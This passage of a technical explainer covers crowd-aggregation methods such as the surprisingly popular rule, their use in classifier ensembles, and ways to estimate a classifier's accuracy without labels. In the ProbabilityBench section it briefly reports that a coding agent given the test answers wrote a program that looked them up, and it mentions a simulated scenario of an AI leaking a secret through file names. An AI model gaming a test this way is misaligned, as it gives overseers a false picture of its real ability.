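Chen and colleagues propose population-mean-based aggregation, which uses only beliefs about the answer. Everyone reports their probabilities, and some people also predict the average probabilities.

For a yes-or-no question, let x be the average probability that people would give "yes" if "yes" were correct, and y the average if "no" were correct. The analyst doesn't know x or y, but someone whose own probability for "yes" is r should expect an average of r × x + (1 − r) × y. Two people with different values of r provide two equations, which the analyst can solve for x and y.

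In the Philadelphia model, a yes voter expects the average to be 25/42 and a no voter expects 11/21, so

- 2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 25/42
- 1/6 × x + 5/6 × y = 11/21

The solution is x = 9/14 and y = 1/2. In the Columbia model, the expected averages are 5/12 and 7/24, and the solution is x = 1/2 and y = 1/4. The actual average probability for "yes" is 1/2 in both models. This equals y in the Philadelphia model, so the answer is "no", and x in the Columbia model, so the answer is "yes".

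With more answers, the method needs as many respondents as there are answers, and none of their sets of probabilities can be a combination of the others'. It solves the three-signal example above, because the average probabilities it recovers for answer 1 match the actual ones. It doesn't solve the three-coin example when each person sees one toss, because there are only two different sets of beliefs and three unknowns. If each person saw two tosses, there would be three sets of beliefs and the method would work.

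Two carefully chosen respondents are enough in theory, but the equations can magnify errors in their reports. If one person assigns "yes" a probability of 60% and another assigns it 55%, the solution for x is nine times the first person's expectation minus eight times the second's. An error of one percentage point in the first expectation moves x by nine points. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a regression to everyone's reports, which averages out independent errors.

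Shared mistakes don't average out, but the method still works for a yes-or-no question if the absolute values of the average errors about x and y add up to less than the distance between x and y. For Philadelphia that distance is 1/7, so the crowd's average errors about the two averages can add up to about 14 percentage points.

When there are two possible answers, a simpler procedure compares the actual average probability with one person's expectation of it. That expectation lies between x and y, so if the actual average for "yes" is higher than expected, "yes" is correct. Chen and colleagues included this as Procedure 5 in a 2021 version of their paper, but the inequality is backwards under the paper's definition of beliefs as probabilities of the first answer. With "yes" as the first answer, the printed procedure gives "yes" for Philadelphia, where the average of 1/2 is below the yes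 voter's expectation of 25/42, and "no" for Columbia, where 1/2 is above 5/12. The inequality would be right if beliefs were probabilities of the second answer, as they are in one of the paper's proofs. The 2026 revision omits the procedure.

### Small groups

All of these guarantees rely on a large crowd. In a small group, the most an analyst can hope to recover is the probability that someone would reach if they knew the information structure and saw everyone's signals. Chen and colleagues prove that second-order predictions don't always reveal this probability, even with further questions of the same kind.

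In their example, one expert gives an answer a probability of 2/3, another gives it 1/3, and each is certain of the other's forecast. One model has eight equally likely situations. The first expert's evidence leaves three of them, and the answer is correct in two. The second expert's evidence also leaves three, and the answer is correct in one. Only two situations fit both experts' evidence, and the answer is correct in one of those, so the combined probability is 1/2.

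In a second model, both experts make the same forecasts as in the first and are just as certain of each other's forecasts. But the only situation that fits both experts' evidence and has a positive probability is one where the answer is wrong. An analyst who saw the forecasts and the second-order predictions couldn't tell whether the combined probability was 1/2 or 0.

The analyst could also ask what each expert thinks the other expects them to say, and so on. For any finite number of such questions, some pair of models gives the same responses but different combined probabilities. The full infinite sequence would determine the combined probability when there are finitely many possible signals, but nobody can collect it. This is consistent with the results for large crowds, where the average belief alone is enough to identify the correct answer once the analyst knows what average to expect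 under each answer.

### Getting honest reports

The surprisingly popular rule gives respondents a new way to cheat. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict very few yes votes, which makes the actual yes vote look surprisingly high. Suppose 30 people answer the Philadelphia question, 20 of them (67%) vote yes, and everyone makes the ideal predictions. If six of the yes voters changed their predictions to 0%, the average prediction would fall from 81% to 64%, and the rule would pick "yes".

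Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for accurate predictions, and it also pays them for their answer according to

log(actual share of votes for the answer / predicted share).

In the Philadelphia model, with a simple average of the predictions and natural logarithms, "no" scores 0.56 and "yes" scores −0.19. Voters don't know these scores in advance, because they don't know which world they are in. Someone who believes the answer is yes can expect about 0.01 from voting yes and −0.58 from voting no. Someone who believes it is no can expect −0.14 from voting yes and 0.28 from voting no. Both do better by voting honestly, provided others are honest too.

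The scheme never uses the correct answer, so it can also reward honesty on questions such as whether people like a new product. Chen and colleagues describe a similar scheme for their own method. It pays people who predict the average belief according to the actual average, and pays everyone else according to the answer the method recovers. Neither scheme helps much against someone who cares more about the outcome than the payment.

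### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on four kinds of question. For one kind, participants judged artworks. They were either art professionals, mostly gallery managers, or MIT graduate students with no training in art.

| Questions | Respondents | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people at MIT | 50 for each group |
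| True-or-false trivia | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Artworks, above or below $30,000 | 20 art professionals, 20 graduate students | 90 for each group |

Across all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, including 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. On the items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. (The paper reports 290 such items, but the three studies it lists add up to 210.) In every study, the rule also had the highest Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the truth beyond chance.

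This is good evidence that real people's predictions contain useful information, but the size of the improvement is harder to generalise from. The three groups answered the same 50 questions about capitals, and both art groups judged the same 90 works, so the 490 items come from 300 distinct questions. Each question about capitals asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital. On such questions, shared knowledge can easily mislead a majority while a minority knows better, which is exactly the problem the rule addresses.

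The predictions were less informative in the trivia study, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When the average prediction is near 50%, the rule has nearly the same threshold as majority vote. For the artworks, by contrast, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, which corrected the panels' bias towards low prices.

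Even if the theory is right, a single small study can easily fail to show that the surprisingly popular rule beats majority vote. In the researchers' simulations, majority vote among ideal respondents already did well, so with 50 questions and 30 respondents the rule was significantly better in only 392 of 1,000 studies and significantly worse in none.

### Later tests

Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked 199 people at the National University of Singapore about the prices of 20 NFTs (digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain). Each person saw ten NFTs and, for each one, divided 100% among four price ranges and predicted the average division that other participants would give.

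The surprisingly popular rule can't choose among four ranges, so the researchers had it choose between the lower two and the upper two. It was right on 10 of the 20 NFTs, and their own method was right on 12, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who always guessed the lower two ranges would have been right on 11.

On the four-way question, their method was off by an average of 1.25 ranges, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average probability. This difference was just significant (p = 0.048) with a statistical correction that used participants' scores on a quiz about NFTs, but not without it (p = 0.07). Always guessing the second-cheapest range would have given an average error of 0.85, although nobody could have known in advance that this was the best range to guess.

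The results may have been poor partly because participants expected other people to think much as they did. For 16 of the 20 NFTs, the average belief and the average prediction were too close to distinguish statistically. The theory predicts which answer should be surprisingly popular, but doesn't guarantee that the surprise will be large enough to measure.

Other researchers have adapted the method to handle noisy reports. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, treat people's votes and predictions as imperfect versions of the ideal ones and estimate a probability for each answer. They report that their model performed well compared with other statistical models on seven studies, but these seem to be the seven from the Nature paper, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of question. A later, related article,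 *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom Based on Predicting Opinions of Others*, describes a model that can also estimate each person's expertise when they answer several questions. Computer scientists have also adapted the surprisingly popular rule to rankings, and their version outperformed many voting rules that ignore predictions.

The evidence from sport and elections is less direct. Boston University's *the wisdom of the crowd and prediction markets* describes a study by Dai, Jia and Kou that estimated the outcomes of sports events from the positions of bookmakers and of bettors on each team. Their estimator made predictions significantly more accurate when enough people took part. But it used trading positions instead of second-order predictions, so the study tested an idea related to the surprisingly popular rule, not the rule itself.

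IESE Insight describes a trader known as Théo who made an estimated $85 million betting on an election. He relied on polls that used the "neighbor method", which asks people how they think their neighbours will vote. One successful bet is weak evidence for the method. Predicting an election is also easier in one respect than identifying the capital of Pennsylvania, because neighbours' votes help decide the election, but people's opinions don't affect which city is the capital.

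### What respondents have to know

These methods require respondents to know a lot, although the analyst doesn't need to know the signal prior. For the surprisingly popular rule, people need a reasonable idea of how others would vote if each answer were correct. Their average prediction has to fall between the two possible vote shares, but they don't need to agree on exact numbers.

Psychologists have found that people's predictions depend on their own answers. In one study that McCoy and Prelec describe, about half of the students surveyed said they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Those students predicted that 61% of others would do the same, while students who refused predicted 30%. This fits the theory, since an ideal respondent also treats their own answer as evidence about other people.

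But people could produce the same pattern without knowing anything about the alternative world. Suppose everyone predicts that 60% of people will agree with them. If a share s of people votes yes, the average prediction for "yes" is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.2s. The actual share s is higher than this only when s is above one half, so the surprisingly popular rule always gives the same answer as majority vote. The rule can correct a mistaken majority only if at least some people know that their view is unusual, or that the majority's view would be common whether or not it was true.

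Respondents also need separate sources of information. If they all rely on the same few, even a large crowd has little more evidence than those sources provide. Chen and colleagues allow some correlation between people's signals, but they warn that their assumption doesn't suit a political question if everyone gets their information from the same few unreliable news sources.

Misleading evidence is a harder problem. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, and that this answer may be false. They suggest wording questions accordingly, for example by asking whether an outcome is more likely than not "given current evidence".

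Misleading evidence can even make the rule worse than majority vote. Suppose a hoax convinces 20% of people that a harmless food additive is poisonous. They know their view is unusual and predict that 20% of others share it. Everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so "poisonous" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, while majority vote is right. If the additive really were poisonous and only toxicologists and their readers knew, the votes and predictions could be the same.

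## What does the theorem say about machine-learning ensembles?

An ensemble is a group of classifiers whose judgments of the same items are combined, usually by majority vote. Luo and Liu apply Theorem 1 to ensembles by renaming signals as coded feature vectors, possible answers as class labels, and respondents as classifiers, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

Luo and Liu read the result as a limit on majority voting and on any other method that uses only posteriors. But ordinary classification doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises, so when majority voting fails, the theorem is rarely the reason.

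### Two versions of the theorem

The 2019 paper states the theorem with the same two inputs as the original: the distribution of feature vectors given the correct label, and correctly computed posteriors. The 2022 journal version mentions only the posteriors. This is a weaker claim, since an analyst with less information has less chance of finding the answer. But the proof still treats the distribution of feature vectors as known and builds the same alternative world, so it establishes the stronger claim too.

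In the journal version, Luo and Liu also assume that the classifiers' outputs are independent and identically distributed given the label, and that the learner knows how one classifier's prediction depends on another's. The proof of Theorem 1 uses neither assumption. They matter for the paper's version of Theorem 2, which says that predictions of the vote for the correct label will be too low.

The journal version uses the letter Q both for the posterior and for the share of classifiers that vote for a label. These two quantities can differ greatly. In the general clinic, a lesion with an irregular border has a one-in-three chance of being malignant, but fifteen copies of the crude classifier would all label it "malignant".

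### One feature vector per item

In the original model, each respondent has a private signal, so one question produces many independent pieces of evidence. In an ensemble, all the classifiers normally receive the same feature vector. They disagree because they use different algorithms or learned from different data. Adding more classifiers doesn't add new data about the case, such as another photograph of a lesion.

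To observe the actual signal distribution, an analyst would need many feature vectors that all share one unknown label. A hospital's incoming photographs instead show a mixture of benign and malignant lesions. The distribution of feature vectors in that mixture is

p(s) = Σ p(s | y) × p(y),

where the sum runs over the labels y. This is the signal prior, the quantity that the proof of Theorem 1 leaves free.

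Multiplying the signal prior by the correct posteriors gives the whole table of probabilities. In the general clinic, 27% of lesions have irregular borders and a posterior of 1/3, and 73% have regular borders and a posterior of 1/73. So 9% of all lesions are malignant with irregular borders and 1% are malignant with regular ones. These figures match the original table, and calculating them required no biopsies. A doctor still can't tell which irregular lesions are malignant, but only one set of accuracies fits these probabilities. In practice, the hard part is getting correct posteriors, which the theorem assumes.

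Labelled training data also normally fix the signal prior. According to the journal version's proof, the training data reveal the distribution of feature vectors for the correct label. But a labelled training set reveals this distribution for every label, and how common each label is. If the new items come from the same source, nothing in the proof can still be chosen freely. This was true of Luo and Liu's supervised experiments, so the theorem didn't limit what a method could achieve there.

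A simpler reason majority voting can fail is that classifiers make the same mistakes. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that errors tend to cancel out if they are uncorrelated and each classifier is right more than half the time. With correlated errors, the majority can do worse than the average classifier, though its error rate is never more than twice the average, because at least half the classifiers are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. For example, if two of three classifiers are wrong on 60% of items and all three are right on the rest, the average error rate is 40% and the majority's is 60%.

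### Where the premises do hold

The theorem applies more naturally to a batch of items that share one label. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) describes several such problems. In one, a group of cells is either all healthy or all anomalous, and the task is to classify the group. In another, the frames of a video all show the same person's face.

These problems usually come with labelled training examples, which show what cells of each kind look like. But suppose a laboratory buys a program that gives each cell a probability of being anomalous, and the seller discloses nothing about the training data. On one patient's slide, two thirds of the cells get a probability of 2/3 and the rest get 1/6, the same numbers as in the Philadelphia and Columbia models. The slide is healthy if 7/12 of the cells in the seller's data were anomalous, but anomalous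 if only 1/3 were. The laboratory can't tell which is true from the program's output, even with an unlimited number of cells.

Even here, the cells must be independent given the label, and the program's probabilities must be correct for the population its training data came from. The first condition is doubtful because cells from one patient probably resemble each other in ways unrelated to disease. The example still shows that the seller could resolve the ambiguity by disclosing one number, the share of anomalous cells in the training data.

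An ensemble could also come closer to the original model if each classifier received its own evidence, such as a different medical test on the same patient. The theorem would then require many such tests, all equally informative and independent given the diagnosis.

### The two algorithms

The heuristic version of Luo and Liu's method trains additional models to stand in for second-order predictions. For two labels, 0 and 1, it works as follows.

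1. Train K classifiers on labelled data.
2. For each training item and each classifier, calculate the share of the other K − 1 classifiers that give the same label.
3. For each classifier, train two regressors (models that predict a number) to predict this share from the feature vector. One learns from the items that the classifier labelled 0, and the other from the items it labelled 1.
4. On a new item, use the regressor that matches each classifier's vote. Convert its prediction into a predicted share of votes for label 1, and average these predictions over the classifiers. Luo and Liu call the result the prior.
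5. Choose label 1 if its actual share of the votes is higher than this prior, and label 0 if it is lower.

With 15 classifiers and two labels, this takes 30 regressors. If there are more than two labels, the algorithm picks the one whose vote share most exceeds its prior. In one example, six of 15 classifiers labeled a handwritten digit 0 and seven labeled it 8. The priors were about 28% for 0 and 41% for 8, so the algorithm chose 0, which was correct.

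The discriminative version drops the predictions about other classifiers and uses the labelled training items to train one more classifier, which predicts from an item's feature vector whether the majority labelled it correctly. When it predicts that the majority is wrong, the algorithm switches to the minority's label, or to the most popular minority label if there are several. This is ordinary supervised learning with a new target. It can work well if the majority's mistakes follow a pattern, but it needs correct labels to learn that pattern.

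### Where the surprise comes from

Suppose 9 of 15 classifiers vote for label 1. Each of the nine agrees with 8 of the other 14. For each of the remaining six, 9 of the other 14 vote for label 1. If the regressors predict these shares perfectly, the prior is

(9 × 8/14 + 6 × 9/14) / 15 = 9/15,

which is exactly the vote share. The same thing happens for any number of votes. If n₁ of K classifiers vote for label 1, the prior is

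[n₁ × (n₁ − 1)/(K − 1) + (K − n₁) × n₁/(K − 1)] / K = n₁/K.

Luo and Liu include this calculation in the journal version. They conclude that the algorithm must train regressors, because a prior computed directly from the votes could never differ from the vote share. But the calculation also applies to a regressor that has learned its task perfectly. Once the classifiers are trained, the feature vector determines all their votes, so a flexible enough regressor with enough data could predict their agreement exactly. No item would then produce a surprise, and the algorithm has no rule for such ties.

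Any surprise therefore comes from the regressors' errors. The vote share minus the prior equals the average amount by which the regressors underestimate the votes for label 1. Luo and Liu say the heuristic version's performance depends on the quality of its regressors, but improving them eventually removes the signal the method uses.

People's predictions don't have this problem. In the Philadelphia model, the gap between the predicted 81% and the actual 67% remains however well people reason, because they don't know what signals others received. Theorem 2 relies on these predictions, which average over the possible worlds. A regressor trained to predict actual agreement doesn't produce them, so the theorem doesn't justify the heuristic algorithm.

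The algorithm could still work for another reason. An imperfect regressor tends to smooth over similar inputs, so the prior is roughly the usual vote for items like this one. If similar emails usually get 70% of the votes for "spam" and this one gets 60%, the algorithm chooses "not spam". That helps if the classifiers call too many such emails spam. But the regressors learn only from agreement among the classifiers, so the algorithm makes the same choice even if the usual votes are right. It can even overturn a vote of 14 to 1 for "spam" if similar emails usually get 95%.

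A closer analogue of the human method would hide the feature vector from the regressors and let them use only their own classifier's vote. If the classifiers are interchangeable, let α be the probability that another classifier votes for label 1 when this one does, and β the probability when this one doesn't. For a vote share of v, the prior is then v × α + (1 − v) × β. The vote share exceeds it when

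v > β / (1 − α + β),

and the right-hand side is the average vote share for label 1 over all items. If the classifiers call 27% of lesions malignant on average, the rule calls a lesion malignant when more than 27% of them do.

If a large ensemble satisfied the journal version's independence assumption, this rule would almost never be wrong. The vote share would be nearly identical for all malignant lesions and above the average, while benign lesions would all have nearly the same below-average share.

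Luo and Liu's own results show that real ensembles are far from independent. On Spambase, a set of emails labeled as spam or not, the majority vote of their 15 classifiers was right on 73.6% of 2,300 test emails. If the classifiers were independent and equally accurate on both labels, each would have to be right about 58% of the time to produce this result, and about 61% of the votes would split 8 to 7 or 9 to 6. Only 149 votes, or 6.5%, were that close. Even if the classifiers' accuracy differed between spam and other emails, independence would still make at least a quarter of the votes that close.

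*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) examines why methods based on second-order predictions can fail when the voters are different large language models. It proposes a variant of the surprisingly popular rule that provably has an advantage over majority voting in the paper's theoretical model.

### Luo and Liu's experiments

In the 2019 paper, Luo and Liu tested both algorithms on 12 small datasets, six with two labels and six with more. They chose small datasets so that the classifiers would make mistakes. They trained each of five standard learning algorithms three times, with 6%, 8% or 10% of the training labels flipped, which gave 15 classifiers.

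The paper's main measure is the net number of additional correct answers on items where the classifiers strongly disagree, which with two labels means a vote of 8 to 7 or 9 to 6. On Spambase, it reports a gain of 48 out of 149 for the heuristic version and 70 out of 76 for the discriminative version. It is unclear why the totals differ, since the same classifiers should produce the same close votes. The paper's journal version uses 149 for both, which reduces the discriminative version's gain from 92% to 47% of these items.

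The journal version also reports how often the majority was right on the close votes, so we can add a comparison with a rule that always reverses the majority on these items.

| Dataset | Close votes | Majority right | Heuristic right | Discriminative right | Reversal right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 51 | 42 | 50 | 46 | 9 |
| Movie reviews | 37 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 26 |
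| Spambase | 149 | 42 | 90 | 112 | 107 |
| Australian credit | 43 | 27 | 33 | 31 | 16 |
| German credit | 45 | 30 | 36 | 31 | 15 |

On Spambase, where the gains were largest, always reversing close votes would have beaten the heuristic version and nearly matched the discriminative one. On movie reviews it would have beaten both. Knowing when to reverse requires labels, but Luo and Liu had labelled training data that might have shown it. A majority that is right on only 28% of close votes suggests that the ensemble is biased towards one label, and moving the voting threshold might fix much of this. Luo and Liu also noticed that on one of the datasets with several labels, most of the answers the heuristic version corrected had the same label, as a shifted threshold would produce.

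Close votes are a small part of most datasets, so the overall improvements are smaller. The 2019 paper compares overall accuracy on three datasets. On the breast cancer dataset, the heuristic version scored 96.13%, three established ensemble methods each scored 95.07%, and the discriminative version scored 94.01%. The heuristic version's lead over the established methods is three of the 284 test cases. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the paper reports no error bars or significance tests.

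The journal version covers nine of the 12 datasets, leaving out the three where the heuristic version had gained the smallest share of close votes in 2019. On the remaining nine, the heuristic version beat majority voting by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on the breast cancer dataset is 95.42% in one comparison and 96.13% in another.

This version does include significance tests. Across the nine datasets, both algorithms did significantly better than AdaBoost, random forests and a weighted majority vote, but not significantly better than stacking, which trains another model to combine the classifiers' outputs. The tests compare average performance across datasets, so they don't measure how much a result would change with another random split or different label noise.

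### Results with few labels

The journal version also applies the algorithms to semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training items have labels. The methods it builds on make several altered copies of each unlabelled item, have a model classify each copy, and combine the results into a "pseudo-label" for further training. Luo and Liu used their algorithms to choose the pseudo-label when the model classified the copies differently.

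| Test accuracy | Existing method | Heuristic | Discriminative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 91.59% | 92.62% | 91.90% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 78.20% | 80.75% | 79.52% |
| Yahoo! Answers (text) | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| AG News (text) | 88.3% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

The improvements are consistent, but better pseudo-labels may not explain all of them. On CIFAR-10, the heuristic version corrected a net 70 of 36,000 pseudo-labels, and the final model got 103 more of the 10,000 test images right. On CIFAR-100, it corrected a net 98 pseudo-labels, and the final model got 255 more test images right. So few changes to the training data seem unlikely to have such a large effect. Accuracy can also vary between training runs of the same model, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

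These experiments used labels too. The image models had 14,000 labelled examples and the text models had 100 per class. The algorithms also used these examples to learn when to override the majority.

### A second team's results

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A New Ensemble Strategy Based on Surprisingly Popular Algorithm*, reran the heuristic version as a baseline for their own method. They also used 15 classifiers trained with noisy labels, but replaced one of the five learning algorithms. The heuristic version did worse than majority voting on six of their eight datasets, including all three in the table below, which Luo and Liu had also used.

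| Dataset | Luo and Liu: majority | Luo and Liu: heuristic | Shi and colleagues: majority | Shi and colleagues: heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian credit | 81.74% | 84.06% | 86.95% | 83.18% |
| German credit | 76.00% | 77.20% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Spambase | 73.57% | 75.83% | 93.61% | 92.78% |

Shi and colleagues had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, so this isn't conclusive evidence against it. But the Spambase results suggest that Luo and Liu's largest gains depended on an unusually weak ensemble. Changing one of the five learning algorithms probably doesn't explain the 20-point difference between the two majority votes, because a random forest of 15 trees also got 92.95% in the new study and only 74.65% in the old one.

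## Can one classifier's accuracy be read from its unlabelled inputs and confidences?

Suppose a hospital has a single program and nothing to compare it with. The hospital has every photograph, along with the program's answer and confidence for each, but no diagnoses. These observations are consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

To see why, suppose the photographs and the classifier h stay fixed and only the correct labels change. For any accuracy a from 0 to 1, the correct label of each photograph x could be h(x) with probability a and some other label otherwise. The classifier is always right if a = 1 and always wrong if a = 0. The hospital sees the same photographs, answers and confidences whatever a is, because the classifier computes its answers and confidences from the photographs. A classifier that is 99% confident about every lesion would therefore be just as confident if it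 were always wrong.

Old labels from another hospital rule out some of these worlds only if something connects the two hospitals, so we need to know which connections are enough.

### When the confidences are right

A hospital's stream of photographs reveals the signal prior, so if the program's posteriors are correct for its own patients, the accuracy follows.

For an input x, the probability that the classifier is right is P(h(x) | x), the posterior probability of the label it chose. Averaging over the inputs gives

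accuracy = Σ p(x) × P(h(x) | x).

If the program's confidence is 0.9 on 60% of the photographs and 0.6 on the other 40%, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

Out of 1,000 lesions, we would expect 60 mistakes among the 600 confident answers and 160 among the other 400, though the hospital couldn't tell which answers are wrong. If the labels are independent given the photographs, the actual accuracy on the 1,000 lesions has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points.

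Calibration is enough for this calculation, even if the posteriors are not correct for each photograph. In the general clinic, where 10% of lesions are malignant, a program could call every lesion benign with 90% confidence. Its average confidence would equal its accuracy, even though it doesn't distinguish between lesions. The calculation requires only that average confidence match accuracy, so overconfidence on some lesions can offset underconfidence on others.

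But the hospital can't check even the average without labels. If only 70% of the answers with confidence 0.9 were right, and only half of those with confidence 0.6, the accuracy would be 62% instead of 78%, but the photographs, answers and confidences would be the same.

### How good current models' probabilities are

Labels alone don't show whether a probability is right for a particular case, because each case usually has only one outcome. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by simulating the cases. They choose the probabilities of a set of underlying factors and a rule that turns the factors into an outcome. A model then reads a memo that reveals only some of the factors. Summing over the possible values of the hidden factors gives the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. For example, one memo describes a paper submitted for peer review,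 and the exact probability that it is accepted is 86.0%.

The other two simulated settings are companies defaulting on debt and an AI system leaking a secret through file names. The researchers tested eight general-purpose language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. They gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes. They scored each model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse its probabilities predict outcomes than the exact probabilities do, and is zero only when the two match. GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored best on the other two settings.

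More examples improved both the decision model Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna on credit risk, but only Jev on peer review. Going from no examples to 50 improved Jev's peer review score from 0.248 to 0.203, while Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna would have scored better by always answering with the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%. That would score about 0.36, according to the benchmark's own figures for how uncertain the outcomes are.

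These scores don't directly show how well the probabilities would estimate accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. However, an inequality that Dai and colleagues use for calibration limits the gap between average confidence and accuracy to the square root of half the KL divergence. For Jev's KL divergence of 0.203, that limit is 32 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points, the KL divergence would have to be 0.005 or less.

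The formula also assumes that the classifier gets its information about the labels only from the inputs. In one credit-risk test, the researchers gave a coding agent the test answers, and it wrote a program that looked them up. The program was right on all 500 cases, but its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%, slightly below the 97.5% that the best possible use of the memos would achieve. The 96.1% figure is a better guide than the 100% score to how the program would do if the outcomes were drawn again.

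### If only the mix of inputs changes

A hospital that doesn't trust a program's confidences may still have labelled cases from elsewhere. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input is the same in both places, and only how often each input occurs differs.

Take the labelled table from the general clinic, where a third of irregular lesions are malignant and 72 out of 73 regular ones are benign. A new clinic sees irregular borders on 55% of its lesions instead of 27%. If the old posteriors still hold, the crude classifier, which calls irregular lesions malignant and regular ones benign, has an accuracy of

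0.55 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 72/73 = 62.7%.

Reweighting the old cases gives the same result. Each irregular lesion gets a weight of 55/27 (about 2.04), and each regular one gets a weight of 45/73 (about 0.62). The 90 malignant irregular lesions that the classifier got right then count as 183, and the 720 benign regular ones count as 444, for a total of 627 correct out of 1,000. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula, in which each labelled case has the weight pₜ(x) / pₛ(x), where pₜ and pₛ are the frequencies of its input in the new (target) and old (source) populations. This method needs only labels and the ratio of the frequencies, not a model of the posteriors.

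Reweighting works only where the inputs overlap. If the new clinic also photographs lesions on fingernails and the old one never did, no weighting of the old photographs can make up for the missing cases. Suppose nail lesions make up 10% of the new photographs and the estimated accuracy on the rest is 80%. The overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 72%, if the program is always wrong about nails, to 82%, if it is always right.

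The old labels can have gaps too, since doctors don't choose lesions for biopsy at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives conditions under which one can correct for selective labelling and covariate shift together. Earlier results handled only one at a time.

### If only the mix of classes changes

Under label shift, the likelihoods stay the same and only the share of each class changes. This is a natural assumption if malignant lesions look the same everywhere but are more common in some clinics.

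The classifier's true-positive rate (the share of malignant lesions it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of benign lesions it flags) then carry over from the old clinic. They are 0.9 and 0.2. If π is the unknown share of malignant lesions in the new clinic, the classifier will flag a share of

π × 0.9 + (1 − π) × 0.2.

At the new clinic this share is 55%, so π = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. The accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

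With the old table and the new photographs unchanged, assuming covariate shift gave 62.7%. The following table shows both cases, and the two extreme ones, for 1,000 new lesions.

| | Irregular, malignant | Irregular, benign | Regular, malignant | Regular, benign | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | 183 | 367 | 6 | 444 | 62.7% |
| Label shift | 450 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 85% |
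| Always right | 550 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0 | 550 | 450 | 0 | 0% |

π can be calculated only if the classifier flags malignant and benign lesions at different rates. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change π by ten points. In the example, the same error changes π by only 1.4 points. It barely changes the calculated accuracy, because the classifier does almost equally well on both classes. Garg and colleagues explain that with more than two classes, one can recover the shares if no class's input distribution is a combination of the others'.

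The class share might also change by different amounts in different patient groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) does the calculation separately for each group, then weights the results by group size.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that label shift is false. Under label shift, the flagged share must lie between 20% and 90%, so if the program flagged 95% of lesions at the new clinic, at least one of the old rates must have changed. Covariate shift has no such check, because any mixture of the old inputs is consistent with it.

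A plausible share of flagged lesions doesn't confirm label shift, though. General practitioners may refer the lesions they find hard to judge, so both the malignant and the benign lesions at the referral clinic could be harder to classify. Suppose half of the clinic's lesions are malignant, but the classifier now flags only 70% of those and wrongly flags 40% of the benign ones. It still flags 55% of all lesions, so the clinic would still calculate an accuracy of 85%, when the true accuracy would be 65%.

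### If the class share is known

*Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010) estimates accuracy without any labelled cases. It assumes that the share of each class is already known, for example from statistics on how common a disease is.

In the simplest version, there are two classes and the errors are symmetric, meaning that the classifier has the same accuracy a on both. If p is the known share of positives and q is the share that the classifier labels positive, then

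q = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a),

which gives

a = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If 10% of lesions are malignant and a program flags 26%, its accuracy is (0.26 − 0.9) / (0.2 − 1) = 80%.

The formula fails when p = 0.5, because a program with symmetric errors then flags half of the lesions whatever its accuracy. When p is near 0.5, the estimates are very imprecise. An error in q produces an error in a that is 1.25 times as large when p is 0.1 and ten times as large when p is 0.45. Donmez and colleagues simulated a classifier with 75% accuracy on data where three quarters of the items belonged to one class. They estimated its accuracy as 66% from 100 items, 81% from 250 and 76.5% from 500.

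Symmetric errors are a strong assumption. In the general clinic, the crude classifier is right on 90% of malignant lesions and 80% of benign ones, and it flags 27% of all lesions. The formula gives an accuracy of 78.75%, close to the true 81%. But for a program that calls everything benign, it gives 112.5%. An accuracy above 100% shows that the assumption is wrong, but other violations can go unnoticed because they give believable answers.

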